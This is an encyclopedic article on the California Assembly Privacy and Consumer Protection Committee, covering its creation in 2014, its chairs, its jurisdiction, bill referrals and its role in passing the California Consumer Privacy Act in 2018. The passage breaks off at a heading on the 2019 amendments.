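# The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee: origins, jurisdiction and early history

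## What is the committee, how was it created and who has led it?

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee is a standing committee of the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state's legislature. Standing committees are permanent panels that hear bills in a set subject area and vote on whether to advance them. This committee covers privacy, personal data, information technology and consumer protection, and many of the state's bills on artificial intelligence now go to it first. Toni Atkins, then Speaker of the Assembly, created it in December 2014. Four Democrats have chaired it since: Mike Gatto, Ed Chau, Jesse Gabriel and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Chau was chair in 2018, when the legislature passed his bill AB 375, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA).

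### How a bill moves through the Assembly

California's legislature works in two-year sessions, and a bill that stalls in the first year can start moving again in the second. *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) reports that several did so in 2026. AB 1541 of 2015 is a good example of a bill's route through the legislature because the new committee wrote it. The California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2015) lists the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection as the author, where a legislator's name would usually appear.

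LegiScan's *CA AB1541* lists the dates and votes for the bill. AB 1541 had its first reading on March 26, 2015, and went to the printer. No committee could hear it for another month. During that time, on April 6, the Assembly Rules Committee, which assigns bills to standing committees, referred it to the privacy committee. (Referrals are mostly routine. The Assembly Committee on Rules' *Rules Committee Agenda* (2016) for one March meeting includes a batch of them on the consent list.) The chair reported amendments on April 29, and on May 5 all 11 committee members voted yes. The full Assembly passed the bill 78–0 on May 14.

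The Senate Rules Committee then sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee, which approved it 7–0, and the full Senate passed it 37–0 on June 25. Because the Senate made no amendments, the bill could go to the governor without a concurrence vote in the Assembly, in which the house where a bill began decides whether to accept the other house's changes. Governor Jerry Brown signed AB 1541 on July 14, and the Secretary of State chaptered it the same day, meaning it became law with a chapter number in that year's statutes.

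Bills that cost the state money must also pass the Appropriations Committee in each house, so a policy committee's approval is an early step and often not the hardest one.

Capitol Weekly's *Assembly power line-up takes shape*, an article on the appointments of December 2014, says committee chairs influence policy and help decide which bills leave the house. The Los Angeles Times' *California Assembly* (2023) says chairs have significant power over which bills live or die. Much of that power comes from scheduling, since a bill without a hearing date does not advance. In the 2015–16 session, the Rules Committee sent 224 bills to another committee, Business and Professions, according to the Assembly Committee on Business and Professions' *2015-2016 Legislative Summary* (2017). Staff wrote analyses of 209 of them, and the other 15, about 7%, never got a hearing date. The chair may not have been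 responsible for all 15, because legislators also abandon their own bills.

The staff have a less visible kind of power because they write the committee analysis, the report on a bill that members read before they vote. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Agenda* for April 23, 2019, lists 25 bills for a single afternoon and a staff of two consultants and a secretary. Six bills were on the consent list, which is for bills that nobody is expected to contest, and three of those six were there on condition of amendments. Few members can have studied all 25 bills themselves.

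The chair's power is limited, though. The Rules Committee decides which bills go to the privacy committee, a bill needs votes from a majority of the privacy committee's members to advance, and the Speaker, who appoints the chair, can also reassign them.

### Where privacy bills went before 2014

In the 2013–14 session, no Assembly standing committee had privacy in its name. The subject formally belonged to the Business, Professions and Consumer Protection Committee, whose *Legislative Summary* for 2013 lists "consumer protection generally, including privacy" as part of its jurisdiction. The committee received 123 bills that year, heard 90 and passed 87. A substantial majority of the 123 dealt with licensed professions, from accountants to veterinarians, so privacy probably took up little of its time.

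The Assembly Judiciary Committee also handled consumer protection and privacy bills. Its *2013-2014 Bill Summaries* list bills under business and consumer protection, including ones on software that jumps the queue for online tickets (AB 329) and on what private arbitration companies must disclose (AB 802). Judiciary also received Chau's AB 242, which would have amended the state's law on website privacy policies and would fit in the privacy committee today. LegiScan's *CA AB242* records that he introduced the bill in February 2013 and that it died in the Assembly a year later.

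Besides these two, there was a select committee, which a Speaker sets up to study a subject and hold hearings but which does not take bills through the house. Speaker Robert Hertzberg had put Joe Simitian in charge of a Select Committee on Privacy in May 2001, with internet privacy as its first topic, according to a release from Simitian's office (2001). By 2013, Ed Chau chaired a committee of the same name.

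Techwire's *California Assembly Select Committee on Privacy Holds Hearing* describes one of Chau's sessions, which covered online and mobile-app tracking. The legislature then had 29 privacy bills pending, on subjects from data breaches and medical records to drones and employers' access to social media accounts. Industry witnesses warned that fixed rules would not suit a fast-moving business. The Direct Marketing Association's spokesman argued for self-regulation, saying that only 1 million of the 12 million people who had visited the industry's opt-out site in a year had opted out. Consumer groups wanted people to have a right to know what companies shared about them and a meaningful way to refuse, and both demands reappeared five years later in the CCPA.

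All three committees held a joint hearing on online privacy at Santa Clara University on December 12, 2013. Two were standing committees that shared the bills on the subject, and the third studied it but had no bills to vote on. The program, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Balancing Privacy and Opportunity in the Internet Age* (2013), set aside four hours for witnesses from Google, the Internet Association, the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities. One question for them was whether California's reliance on disclosure, which mainly requires companies to publish a privacy policy, was protecting anyone.

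### Atkins creates the committee

Atkins publicly justified the new committee by citing the threat to privacy rather than this overlap. At a January 2015 press conference, she said consumers needed a strong force to ensure "our privacy remains a right and not a luxury", according to Fox and Hounds Daily's *Veteran Lawmakers Embrace New Committee Assignments*. The Los Angeles Times' *New California Assembly privacy panel is ‘the key committee to watch’* reported that she wanted it to address the use and abuse of digital information about people's health, finances, education and shopping. She also praised the state's record of protecting privacy while encouraging innovation, signaling to the technology industry that she did not mean the committee as an attack on it.

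Atkins had created the committee by December 3, 2014. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2014) for that day prints her letter to the chief clerk listing the session's committee chairs, including Gatto as chair of Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Los Angeles Times article from January 19, 2015, says she created the panel "this month", which is a few weeks too late. The January press conference may explain the error.

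A second letter, in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2014) for December 18, fills the 11 seats. Scott Wilk, a Republican, became vice chair. The other members were Catharine Baker, Ian Calderon, Ling Ling Chang, Ed Chau, Jim Cooper, Matthew Dababneh, Brian Dahle, Richard Gordon and Evan Low. The committee had seven Democrats and four Republicans. Atkins's spokesman, who had reason to promote the Speaker's new committee, told the Los Angeles Times that numerous members had wanted a place. The roster gives his claim some support, because Calderon, Chau, Dababneh and Gordon each chaired another standing committee at the time. Gordon chaired Rules, which refers bills to committees.

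Much of the new committee's jurisdiction came from the Business, Professions and Consumer Protection Committee, which became Business and Professions. That committee's 2015–16 summary lists nine areas of jurisdiction, which include neither privacy nor consumer protection in general. Atkins had moved consumer protection out of a committee busy with professional licenses and given it a chair, a staff and a regular meeting time on Tuesday afternoons.

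### Gatto's year in the chair

Gatto, a lawyer from Los Angeles, had chaired Appropriations until Atkins moved him. *First Hearing of Mike Gatto's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2015), a release dated February 13, announced that the public, not lobbyists, would speak first at the February 24 hearing, through an "Ask Me Anything" session on the web forum Reddit. Anyone with an account could post a question and vote other people's questions up or down, and Gatto would put the popular ones to the members. The committee's official program, *Ask Me Anything* (2015), also allowed questions from people in the hearing room.

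Less than a day after that hearing Gatto and Senator Ted Gaines, a Republican, announced a joint package of bills. Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Senator Gaines & Assemblyman Gatto Announce Privacy & Consumer Protection Act* lists ten proposals, of which only four had bill numbers yet. They make an odd assortment:

- SB 206 would stop public agencies from collecting data from a car's onboard computer beyond what smog checks need.
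- SB 271 would ban drones over schools except in emergencies.
- AB 170 would let parents have the blood samples that hospitals take from newborns destroyed.
- AB 83 was an empty vehicle for whatever privacy law the public drafted on Gatto's wiki page.

The six still to come included a felony of "cyber carjacking", two measures on police body cameras, a minimum standard for encryption, and a ban on televisions that record conversations when nobody is using voice control. The committee itself was to author the television ban.

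At least three of the ten were aimed at government agencies or the police rather than companies, which helps explain how a Republican senator and a Democratic chair could share a platform. Gatto spoke of protection from "government excesses and corporate carelessness", and members of either party could support at least one of those two aims.

AB 83 became a bill on data security. California already required businesses to protect personal information with reasonable security measures. According to CalMatters' *AB 83*, the bill would have widened the definition of personal information to include passport and tax identification numbers, geolocation and biometric data, among other things. It would also have defined "reasonable" as the degree of security that any reasonably prudent business would provide. The privacy committee discussed the bill for six minutes on April 30, 2015. The Senate Judiciary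 Committee discussed it for 26 minutes that July and for another 52 on August 24, 2016, at the end of the session. CalMatters lists no later hearing.

AB 1541, the committee's own bill described above, also concerned the definition of personal information in the data security law. It passed in less than four months with no votes against it, while the more ambitious bill spent over a year in the Senate.

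Bills that passed the committee unanimously could also fail later. AB 259, Dababneh's bill on the privacy of personal information, cleared the committee 11–0 in March 2015 and the full Assembly 80–0 in June. In August the Senate Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, where bills with a significant cost wait for a decision, and it died in the Senate, as LegiScan's *CA AB259* records. None of the committee votes on these bills suggests a partisan fight. In 2015, privacy bills had more difficulty after leaving the new committee than in it.

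### From Gatto to Bauer-Kahan

Gatto chaired the committee for about a year. California Newswire's *Assemblyman Mike Gatto* reported that Atkins made him chair of Utilities and Commerce after Anthony Rendon, who was about to succeed her as Speaker, gave up the post. The article is undated, but it mentions Gatto's plan for a hearing on the gas leak at Porter Ranch, a Los Angeles suburb. The journal of the California State Assembly (2016) for January 12 lists that hearing on the calendar, so Gatto had moved to Utilities and Commerce by then.

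Chau followed him within weeks. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assessing California's Cybersecurity Strategy* (2016), the program for a joint hearing on February 24, 2016, lists him as chair. After becoming Speaker, Rendon kept him as chair for 2017–18, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2016) for December 27. Chau had practiced law for 20 years and worked as an engineer at IBM and a programmer at Unisys, according to Techwire's *Chau*. His two consultants in 2019, Ronak Daylami and Nichole Rapier, already knew the subject from the Senate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *2015-16 Legislative Bill Summaries* lists both among that committee's counsel, and they worked there in the years when AB 1541 and AB 83 came before it.

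Chau was still chair when the 2021–22 session began, according to a list published by California Globe. He left the Assembly in December 2021 to become a judge in Los Angeles County, and Gabriel chaired the committee from 2022. On November 21, 2023, a new Speaker, Robert Rivas, made Gabriel chair of the Budget Committee, according to California YIMBY's *News from Sacramento* (2023). Bauer-Kahan succeeded Gabriel as privacy committee chair in the same reshuffle. Rivas kept her as chair for 2025, and the California State Assembly's *Standing Committees* page still listed her in that role in July 2026.

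| Chair | Took the chair | Left the chair | Earlier seat on the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Gatto | December 3, 2014 | By January 12, 2016 | None (first chair) |
| Ed Chau | By February 24, 2016 | December 2021 | Member from December 2014 |
| Jesse Gabriel | For the 2022 legislative year | November 21, 2023 | Member by 2018 |
| Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | November 2023 | Still chair in July 2026 | Member by April 2019 |

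Every chair after Gatto had served on the committee before leading it. Chau was on the original roster. The committee's *2017–18 Legislative Summary* lists Gabriel as a member under Chau, and the April 2019 agenda lists both Gabriel and Bauer-Kahan. That agenda included several bills to amend the CCPA before it took effect, so two future chairs worked through the details of the state's main privacy law as ordinary members. Speakers can also appoint a chair from outside the committee, as Gatto's appointment shows.

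The next session opens in December 2026, and by December 5 Rivas had not announced who would chair the committee. The delay means little because Rendon in 2016 and Rivas in 2024 both made their appointments on December 27, weeks after the session had opened.

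## Which bills can the committee hear, and how do they reach it?

The Rules Committee assigns bills mainly by subject, and each standing committee publishes a list of the subjects it covers, called its jurisdiction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2017-2018 Legislative Summary* (2019) lists the committee's subjects as privacy, the protection of personal information, data security, information technology, false advertising, charitable solicitations, weights and measures, and consumer protection generally. The committee also oversees the Department of Technology, the state agency for government information technology. In November 2026, the committee's *Welcome to Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* page had almost the same wording and did not mention artificial intelligence.

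### The jurisdiction, item by item

The 2017–18 session produced at least one bill for every item on the list.

| Item | Example | Aim of the bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | SB 1194 | Stop hotels and bus companies from disclosing customer information without a warrant, subpoena or court order, with some exceptions | Became law |
| Personal information | AB 2402 | Stop cannabis businesses from passing on customers' personal information, except to take payment | Became law |
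| Data security | AB 1906 | Make manufacturers build reasonable security features into internet-connected devices | Became law |
| Information technology | AB 22 | Let state agencies and local governments keep public records in cloud storage | Became law |
| False advertising | AB 1138 | Ban misleading advertisements for cats and dogs | Vetoed |
| Charitable solicitations | AB 2556 | Bring crowdfunding for charity under state registration and reporting rules | Stopped in Assembly Appropriations |
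| Weights and measures | AB 347 | Let counties go on charging fees until 2022 for inspecting scales and other measuring devices | Became law |
| Consumer protection generally | SB 313 | Let people who accept an automatic renewal online also cancel it online | Became law |
| Department of Technology | AB 475 | Extend the department's authority to negotiate technology purchases | Became law |

The first three items overlap but deal with different problems. SB 1194 limited who could see a hotel's guest records, AB 2402 limited what a business could do with information it already held, and AB 1906 was about keeping intruders out of devices. AB 1906 and its Senate counterpart, SB 327, would each take effect only if the other did too.

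Brown vetoed the cats and dogs bill because false advertising was already a misdemeanor, punishable by up to six months in jail and a fine of up to $2,500.

The subject of weights and measures now includes equipment for charging electric vehicles. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* lists two bills on such equipment from 2024.

General consumer protection is by far the broadest item in the committee's jurisdiction, and it could plausibly cover a bill on almost anything a business sells. In 2017–18, the committee received bills under it on the odor of butane gas, flame retardants in furniture, autographed memorabilia, online dating contracts and net neutrality.

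### The workload in 2017–18

The Rules Committee referred 119 bills to the privacy committee over the two years. The committee heard 102 of them, and 57 became law. It held 21 bill hearings and four informational or oversight hearings. The bill hearings averaged about five bills each, but the agenda for one afternoon in April 2019 had 25.

Staff also sorted the bills by topic. They counted 39 on consumer protection, 38 on privacy, 12 on the Department of Technology, nine on cybersecurity, eight on information technology, three on drones, three on weights and measures, and one on charitable solicitations.

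These figures add up to 113, not 119. The summary lists only 112 individual entries, including 40 under consumer protection and 36 under privacy, so counting those does not close the gap. The discrepancy is bigger in the later summary, which has topic counts adding up to 81 for 2024, although the committee received 96 bills that year. The topic figures are therefore only a rough guide to the committee's work.

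The sorting was also rough. Staff put the two bills on connected devices under consumer protection, although both were about data security. They put one bill on credit freezes under privacy and another under consumer protection. The near tie between the two largest topics therefore means little, but privacy clearly accounted for only about a third of the committee's bills in the session when the Legislature passed the CCPA.

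Of the 112 measures in the summary, 29 began in the Senate and reached the committee only after the Senate had passed them. The summary lists ten bills that got no further than the privacy committee, including a right-to-repair bill for electronics (AB 2110), a bill on purchases inside video games (AB 2194) and one that would have let school officials search students' phones without consent when investigating misconduct (AB 165). Fifteen stopped in one of the two Appropriations committees, and Brown vetoed six. The privacy committee thus stopped fewer bills than the Appropriations committees did, though the count leaves out bills that survived only because their authors agreed to weaken them.

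Once a bill has a hearing date, its supporters and opponents normally have until noon one week before a Tuesday hearing to submit letters for inclusion in the committee analysis, according to the rules on the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's website. The bill's author must submit amendments earlier, by noon on the Friday 11 days before the hearing, which gives the consultants a settled text to write about.

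### Double referral and the credit freeze bill

Many bills fall within two committees' jurisdictions. The Rules Committee can then order a double referral, which sends the bill to both in turn. The second committee receives the bill only if the first one passes it.

AB 1742 of 2018, by Assemblymember Bill Quirk, took this route. It concerned security freezes, which stop a credit reporting agency from releasing someone's report, making it harder for a thief to borrow in that person's name. According to CalMatters' *AB 1742*, state law let people request a freeze by mail, and the agency then had three business days to impose it. Quirk wanted to allow electronic requests. The version described in the Assembly Committee on Banking and Finance's analysis, *AB 1742* (2018), would have given agencies 15 minutes to act on an electronic request and required them to offer to forward it to the other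 nationwide agencies.

The bill's history on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, shows how the referral worked:

1. On January 16, the Rules Committee referred the bill to Banking and Finance first and the privacy committee second.
2. On April 16, Banking and Finance passed it 8–1 and sent it on.
3. On May 1, the privacy committee passed it 10–0, with amendments.
4. On May 10, the full Assembly passed it 73–0.
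5. On May 24, the Senate Rules Committee sent it to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

LegiScan's *CA AB1742* records no action after that last referral and lists the bill as having died in committee. The bill had passed the Assembly with one vote against it, but it failed in the Senate without a recorded vote.

The order of the two committees can determine whether the privacy committee hears a bill. AB 2435, a Republican bill from the same year, would have given agencies one business day to impose or lift a freeze. LegiScan's *CA AB2435* shows that the bill was referred to the same two committees in the same order but died in Banking and Finance. The privacy committee never considered it, although the committee's summary includes it. Some of the 17 bills that the committee nominally received but did not hear probably also died in another committee first.

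A double referral also produces two committee analyses. In *California's Legislative Committee System* (2020), the lobbyist Chris Micheli points out that courts give these analyses considerable weight when they work out what the legislature intended. A second referral can therefore affect how judges read a law as well as whether it passes.

### What happens when the text changes

Whether the committee can hear a bill depends on what the bill contains at the time, and authors can change that. AB 2370 of 2024, by Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes, began as a ban on using artificial intelligence to replace community college teachers. Later amendments replaced those provisions with ones on the minimum qualifications for teachers. The committee says in its summary that this took the bill out of its jurisdiction. The amended bill became law that year.

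The change can also come after the committee has voted. When the privacy committee passed SB 721, from the same session, the bill would have created a state working group on artificial intelligence. The legislature then turned it into a bill about student housing through a gut and amend, which replaces a bill's whole text but keeps its number and its place in the process. The committee's vote still counted, although its members had approved nothing about housing. The bill died in Assembly Appropriations.

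A similar explanation probably applies to AB 1166, which the 2017–18 summary lists under privacy. Its text is a formula for state grants to students at private colleges, and it died in the Higher Education Committee. The most famous example is AB 375, which was a broadband privacy bill when policy committees heard it in 2017 and became the CCPA a year later.

### The borders with other Assembly committees

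Micheli counted 32 standing committees in the Assembly in 2020, and several of them have a claim on bills about technology or consumers.

The boundary with the Judiciary Committee is the hardest to draw. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Welcome to the Committee on Judiciary* page lists family law, liability for defective products and other injuries, most of the Evidence Code, and the Civil Code, which contains much of California's privacy law. The published lists guide referrals but do not determine them. Quirk's bill would have amended the Civil Code, which is on Judiciary's list, but the Rules Committee referred it to Banking and Finance and the privacy committee.

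The Assembly Committee on Business and Professions handles licensed occupations. According to its *Welcome to the Committee on Business and Professions* page, it also considers whether to create or abolish regulators within the Department of Consumer Affairs. A bill on a licensing board would normally go there, while one on a misleading sales pitch would go to the privacy committee. SB 547 of 2017 involved both committees' subjects. It raised fees for several licensing boards and also dealt with the cost of maintaining state standards for weights and measures, which gave the privacy committee a reason to hear it.

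The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance covers broadband, telecommunications, moving companies and ride-hailing companies, according to its *Welcome to the Committee on Communications and Conveyance* page. Robocalls fall on the border between its jurisdiction and the privacy committee's. Two 2024 bills proposed requiring automatic calls to disclose their use of AI-generated voices, and both appear in the privacy committee's summary. AB 2512 died in Communications and Conveyance, while AB 2905 became law.

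The Assembly Public Safety Committee's *Welcome to the Committee on Public Safety* page describes the committee's primary jurisdiction only as the Penal Code. A bill that creates a crime usually has to go through that committee, whatever technology the crime involves. AB 1873 of 2024, which would have made it a crime to generate child sexual abuse images with artificial intelligence, died there.

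The privacy committee's jurisdiction also overlaps with that of the Assembly's Jobs, Economic Development, and the Economy Committee, which, according to Micheli, includes the "development and expansion of new technologies, except energy". Bills on a new technology could therefore have gone to either committee, and the jobs committee might have treated them mainly as a question of economic growth.

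### The Senate takes a different route

The Senate had no equivalent committee for eleven years after Atkins created the Assembly's. Senate Judiciary handled privacy and consumer protection along with the Civil Code, the courts and family law, so Assembly privacy bills went from a specialist committee to one with a much wider range of legal business. Besides Quirk's bill, three others in the 2017–18 summary stopped there. One was Chau's own AB 2935, which would have required consent before health-monitoring programs could share or sell people's data.

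Monique Limón changed the arrangement soon after she became leader of the Senate in November 2025. She had chaired the Assembly's Banking and Finance Committee when it passed AB 1742. Bloomberg Government's *New California Senate Leader Limón Spotlights Data Protection* (2025) reported that she wanted a new committee to examine the handling of personal data in areas from insurance to health care. A companion article, Bloomberg Law's *New State Senate Leader Eyes Privacy Policy* (2025), described the Senate as following the Assembly's model.

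On January 29, 2026, senators voted 39–0 to adopt SR 74, which formally changed the Senate's rules. It took effect on February 1, according to BillTrack50's *SR74*. Senator Christopher Cabaldon chaired the first bill hearing of the Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection on April 6. By the end of June, the committee had held seven hearings with votes on bills, according to its *Hearings* (2026) page.

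Limón's Senate committee has a narrower jurisdiction than the Assembly committee, written when artificial intelligence was already a major subject of legislation. Its page, *Welcome to the Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, explicitly lists artificial intelligence, along with data privacy, digital technology, the Department of Technology and the California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator. Despite the committee's name, the only consumer protection on the list concerns personal information. The list omits weights and measures, charitable solicitations and false advertisements for pets.

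The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Welcome to the Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* page also still listed privacy and consumer protection in the summer of 2026, and some bills go to both that committee and the Senate privacy committee. At the privacy committee's April 6 hearing, Senator Thomas Umberg raised free-speech concerns about a bill that was due in Judiciary next, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, took him to mean SB 1142, on digital replicas of people's faces and voices.

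## What part did the committee play in the California Consumer Privacy Act?

The committee never voted on the text of the California Consumer Privacy Act. It voted only once on AB 375, the bill that became the act, in May 2017, when the bill was about brochures in video arcades. Chau, the committee's chair, wrote the privacy law with two senators a year later, and the threat of a ballot initiative led the Legislature to pass it within a week. The committee's staff analyzed the final text for the Assembly. The committee played a larger part in 2019, when it took up bills to amend the new law.

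### The earlier versions of AB 375

AB 375 concerned police access to utility records when Chau introduced it on February 9, 2017. According to the committee analysis on CalMatters' *AB 375* (2018), a public agency could give investigators a utility customer's name, address and usage on request. Chau wanted investigators to get a search warrant or the customer's consent. He argued that usage data can reveal when people sleep and work. The California State Sheriffs' Association replied that high electricity use can point to illegal marijuana growing, and that officers might not yet have enough evidence for a warrant.

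Staff wrote that analysis for a March 28 hearing, which the committee canceled at Chau's request. On April 27 he replaced the bill's whole text with the repeal of a rule requiring arcades to keep brochures explaining the ratings on their games. Nobody registered support or opposition. LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018) records that the committee passed this version 10–0 on May 2 and the full Assembly passed it 77–0 on May 11. Chau now had a bill in the Senate that he could use for something else, whether or not he had planned it.

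On June 19, Chau replaced the arcade text with the California Broadband Internet Privacy Act. Earlier that year, Congress and President Trump had repealed federal privacy rules for internet service providers, which the Federal Communications Commission had finalized in October 2016. Chau's bill would have restored similar protections in California. Providers would have needed a customer's consent to use, disclose or sell personal information, and could not have penalized customers who refused. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of California and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported the bill. AT&T, Verizon and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

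On July 18, the Senate Energy, Utilities and Communications Committee approved the broadband bill 9–1 and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 5–2. On September 15, senators voted 24–11 to take it out of their Rules Committee. The next day it went onto the inactive file at Senator Mike McGuire's request, and the full Senate never voted on whether to pass it.

The session summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions only this earlier version, although the text the Assembly had passed was about arcades.

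### The bargain with Alastair Mactaggart

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, wanted voters to pass a privacy law through a ballot initiative. Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)* reports that his campaign had raised $3.05 million by late June 2018, 98.4% of it from him. The opposing campaign had raised $2.15 million from companies including Amazon, AT&T, Facebook and Google.

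Mactaggart (2017) filed an early draft, *The Consumer Right to Privacy Act of 2018*, which would have let people find out what kinds of information a business held about them and which companies had bought it. They could also have told the business to stop selling it, without being charged more for doing so.

Mactaggart collected 629,000 signatures for his initiative and needed 366,000, according to slides he later showed to a Senate committee (Mactaggart, 2019). After a sample of the signatures passed the state's check, the California Secretary of State announced that the initiative would go on the November ballot unless he withdrew it before June 28, 2018. Mactaggart had been negotiating with legislators since April. Hogan Lovells' *California Consumer Privacy Bill Fast-Tracked to Replace November Ballot Initiative* reported that he had promised to withdraw the initiative if they passed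 AB 375 that week. The bill would take effect only if he withdrew the initiative.

Business groups disliked the bill but preferred it to the initiative. The Legislature can amend its own laws by an ordinary vote but usually needs the voters' permission to change a law they passed. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned that if the initiative passed, legislators would be "virtually unable to amend the law in the future". The Association of National Advertisers told its members in *Sweeping New Privacy Bill on Fast Track in California State Legislature* that most industry groups saw a better chance of improving the bill than of defeating the initiative.

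Consumer Watchdog (2018), an advocacy group, also saw an advantage in the bill because it would be easier to amend, though the group promised to campaign for the initiative if the deal failed. Media Alliance, another advocacy group, opposed the deal because it thought the bill was weaker than the initiative.

The committee's staff described the bill as a set of trades. Compared with the initiative, it gave consumers some additional rights and left businesses less exposed to lawsuits.

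| Subject | Initiative | AB 375 |
|---|---|---|
| What people could see | Categories of information about them | Categories and the specific pieces of information |
| Deletion | No right to it | A right to have information deleted, with exceptions |
| Children | Parents exercised their rights | No sale of data on under-16s without consent |
| Recipients of the data | Named companies | Categories of companies |
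| Consumer lawsuits | Broader right to sue | Only after certain data breaches |
| Chance to correct a violation | None | 30 days, where correction was possible |
| Whistleblowers | Special provisions | None |

AB 375 also covered more businesses than the initiative would have. It applied to any company with annual revenue above $25 million, with data on 50,000 or more consumers, households or devices, or with at least half its revenue from selling personal information. The initiative's thresholds were $50 million in revenue and 100,000 consumers, according to the law professor Eric Goldman's *Recap of the California Assembly Hearing on the California Consumer Privacy Act*. Goldman called the lower thresholds a terrible mistake because they brought in small businesses, and he did not know why the negotiators had chosen them.

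Neither Mactaggart nor business groups controlled the bill's wording. Associated Press' *California lawmakers advance last-minute data privacy bill* (2018) reported that legislators dropped Mactaggart's suggested amendments after a coalition funded by technology companies objected. Business groups complained that they faced a "take it, or leave it" choice and had little input in the negotiations.

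### Seven days in June 2018

The Senate took AB 375 off the inactive file on June 21, and the bill's authors replaced the broadband text with the CCPA. They made their last amendments on June 25. Any later change would have put the June 28 deadline at risk, because a constitutional rule that voters approved in 2016 generally bars the Legislature from passing a bill within 72 hours of amending it.

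The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on June 26 and advanced it 5–0. The committee's chair, Hannah-Beth Jackson, supported the bill but told the Associated Press that it still had an "enormous" number of problems. Senator Henry Stern admitted at the hearing, "This initiative put us in a spot," according to a newspaper article republished by Consumer Watchdog.

On June 28 the bill cleared the Senate Appropriations Committee 6–1 and the full Senate 36–0. It then returned to the Assembly, whose rules barred members from taking it up until June 30, two days too late. Members suspended two rules, each by a vote of 54–22, and then accepted the Senate's amendments 73–0. Only seven members did not vote on the bill, so at least 15 of the 22 who had opposed the suspension must have voted for it minutes later. They probably objected to the rush, or they did not want to be on record against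 privacy.

Governor Brown received the bill at 1:30 p.m. and signed it that day. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *California passes landmark privacy legislation* (2018) reported that Mactaggart had agreed to withdraw the initiative.

### The chair, the committee and the staff

Chau played a large part in the act. It passed under his bill's number, and he wrote the text with Senators Bill Dodd and Bob Hertzberg, the former Speaker behind the 2001 select committee on privacy.

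The committee also planned to take part. On June 26, the ANA told its members to expect a hearing in the Assembly privacy committee the next day. The committee's staff wrote an analysis for the hearing (the year is misprinted as 2017) and labeled it an "informational hearing", at which members take testimony but do not vote. Staff explained that, given the short schedule, this was the way to get full testimony before an Assembly policy committee.

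It is less certain that the hearing took place. The Arcadia Chamber of Commerce's *Assembly Privacy Committee Convenes First Informational Hearing*, a release from Chau's office, calls a February 2019 hearing the first, though that might mean only the first since the law passed. Goldman also believed that no legislative hearing had come before it, but he overlooked at least the Senate Judiciary hearing of June 26. Even if the committee met on June 27, it could not have amended or rejected the bill there.

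The staff's contribution is easier to establish. Daylami wrote the analysis for June 27, and she and Rapier wrote the one for the Assembly's concurrence vote. These analyses were the main neutral guide for members who had a few days to consider a long and technical bill, although both consultants worked for the committee that the bill's author chaired. In the analysis for June 27, Daylami nevertheless listed 31 organizations against the bill and five for it, and warned that a second bill would probably have to correct drafting errors.

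Chau's other bills suggest how much the initiative mattered. The committee's summary lists four of his bills from 2017–18 under privacy. AB 375 became law, as did AB 459, which restricts the public release of police recordings of victims of sexual or domestic violence. The other two, both on health data, failed in the Senate. AB 2935 covered health-monitoring programs, and AB 2167 would have extended medical privacy law to digital health feedback systems. Both were much narrower than the CCPA, but neither was backed by an initiative. The broadband version of AB 375 had also stalled without one. Chau's position and expertise helped to shape the CCPA but had not been enough to get comparable bills through the Senate.

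### Rights, enforcement and corrections

The committee's *Understanding the Rights, Protections, and Obligations* (2019), a background paper for its February 2019 hearing, sets out what the law gave Californians:

- They can ask a business what personal information it has collected about them, where it came from and why the business wanted it, and can get the specific pieces.
- They can ask what kinds of information the business sold or disclosed, and what kinds of companies bought it.
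- They can have information deleted if the business collected it from them, with a number of exceptions.
- They can tell a business to stop selling their information. For people under 16, the business needs consent before any sale, and for children under 13 the consent must come from a parent or guardian.
- They are entitled to equal service and prices if they use these rights.

The last right has a large exception, which lets a business offer a different price if the difference relates directly to the value of the consumer's data. Senate Judiciary Committee staff had objected that this could turn a constitutional right into a luxury product.

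The law also defines personal information broadly, as information that identifies, relates to or could reasonably be linked with a particular consumer or household, including browsing history, location and inferences about a person's preferences. A "sale" includes handing over such information for anything of value, not just money.

The attorney general enforces most of the law. A business that fails to correct a violation within 30 days of being notified can face a penalty of up to $2,500, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional. Consumers can sue only over data breaches, for their actual losses or for between $100 and $750 per person per incident.

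The Legislature first corrected the CCPA within three months, through SB 1121. Dodd had written that bill to help victims of data breaches sue, and it was pending in the Assembly privacy committee when the Senate heard AB 375. Legislators rewrote it to make the corrections, and Brown signed it on September 23, 2018.

Some of the changes fixed drafting problems. SB 1121 rewrote the exemptions for medical and financial information, which hospitals had said were defective. It also made clear that items such as an email address count as personal information only if someone could link them to a consumer or household. Others changed policy. The attorney general got six more months, until July 1, 2020, to write regulations, and lost the power to block a consumer's lawsuit over a data breach. Senate Judiciary Committee staff had criticized that power in June, noting that the attorney general would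 not have to give a reason for using it.

SB 1121 also became a target for lobbying. In August 2018, a letter published by the Consumer Federation of America (2018) pointed out proposed wording that would have exempted data shared for advertising. The committee's list of SB 1121's changes does not include such an exemption. Another bill, AB 1680 by Assemblymember Autumn Burke, began as a training program for state technology buyers. Its later text would have banned only "unreasonable" discrimination against consumers who used their CCPA rights. The bill stopped in the Senate Rules Committee.

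### The amendments of 2019

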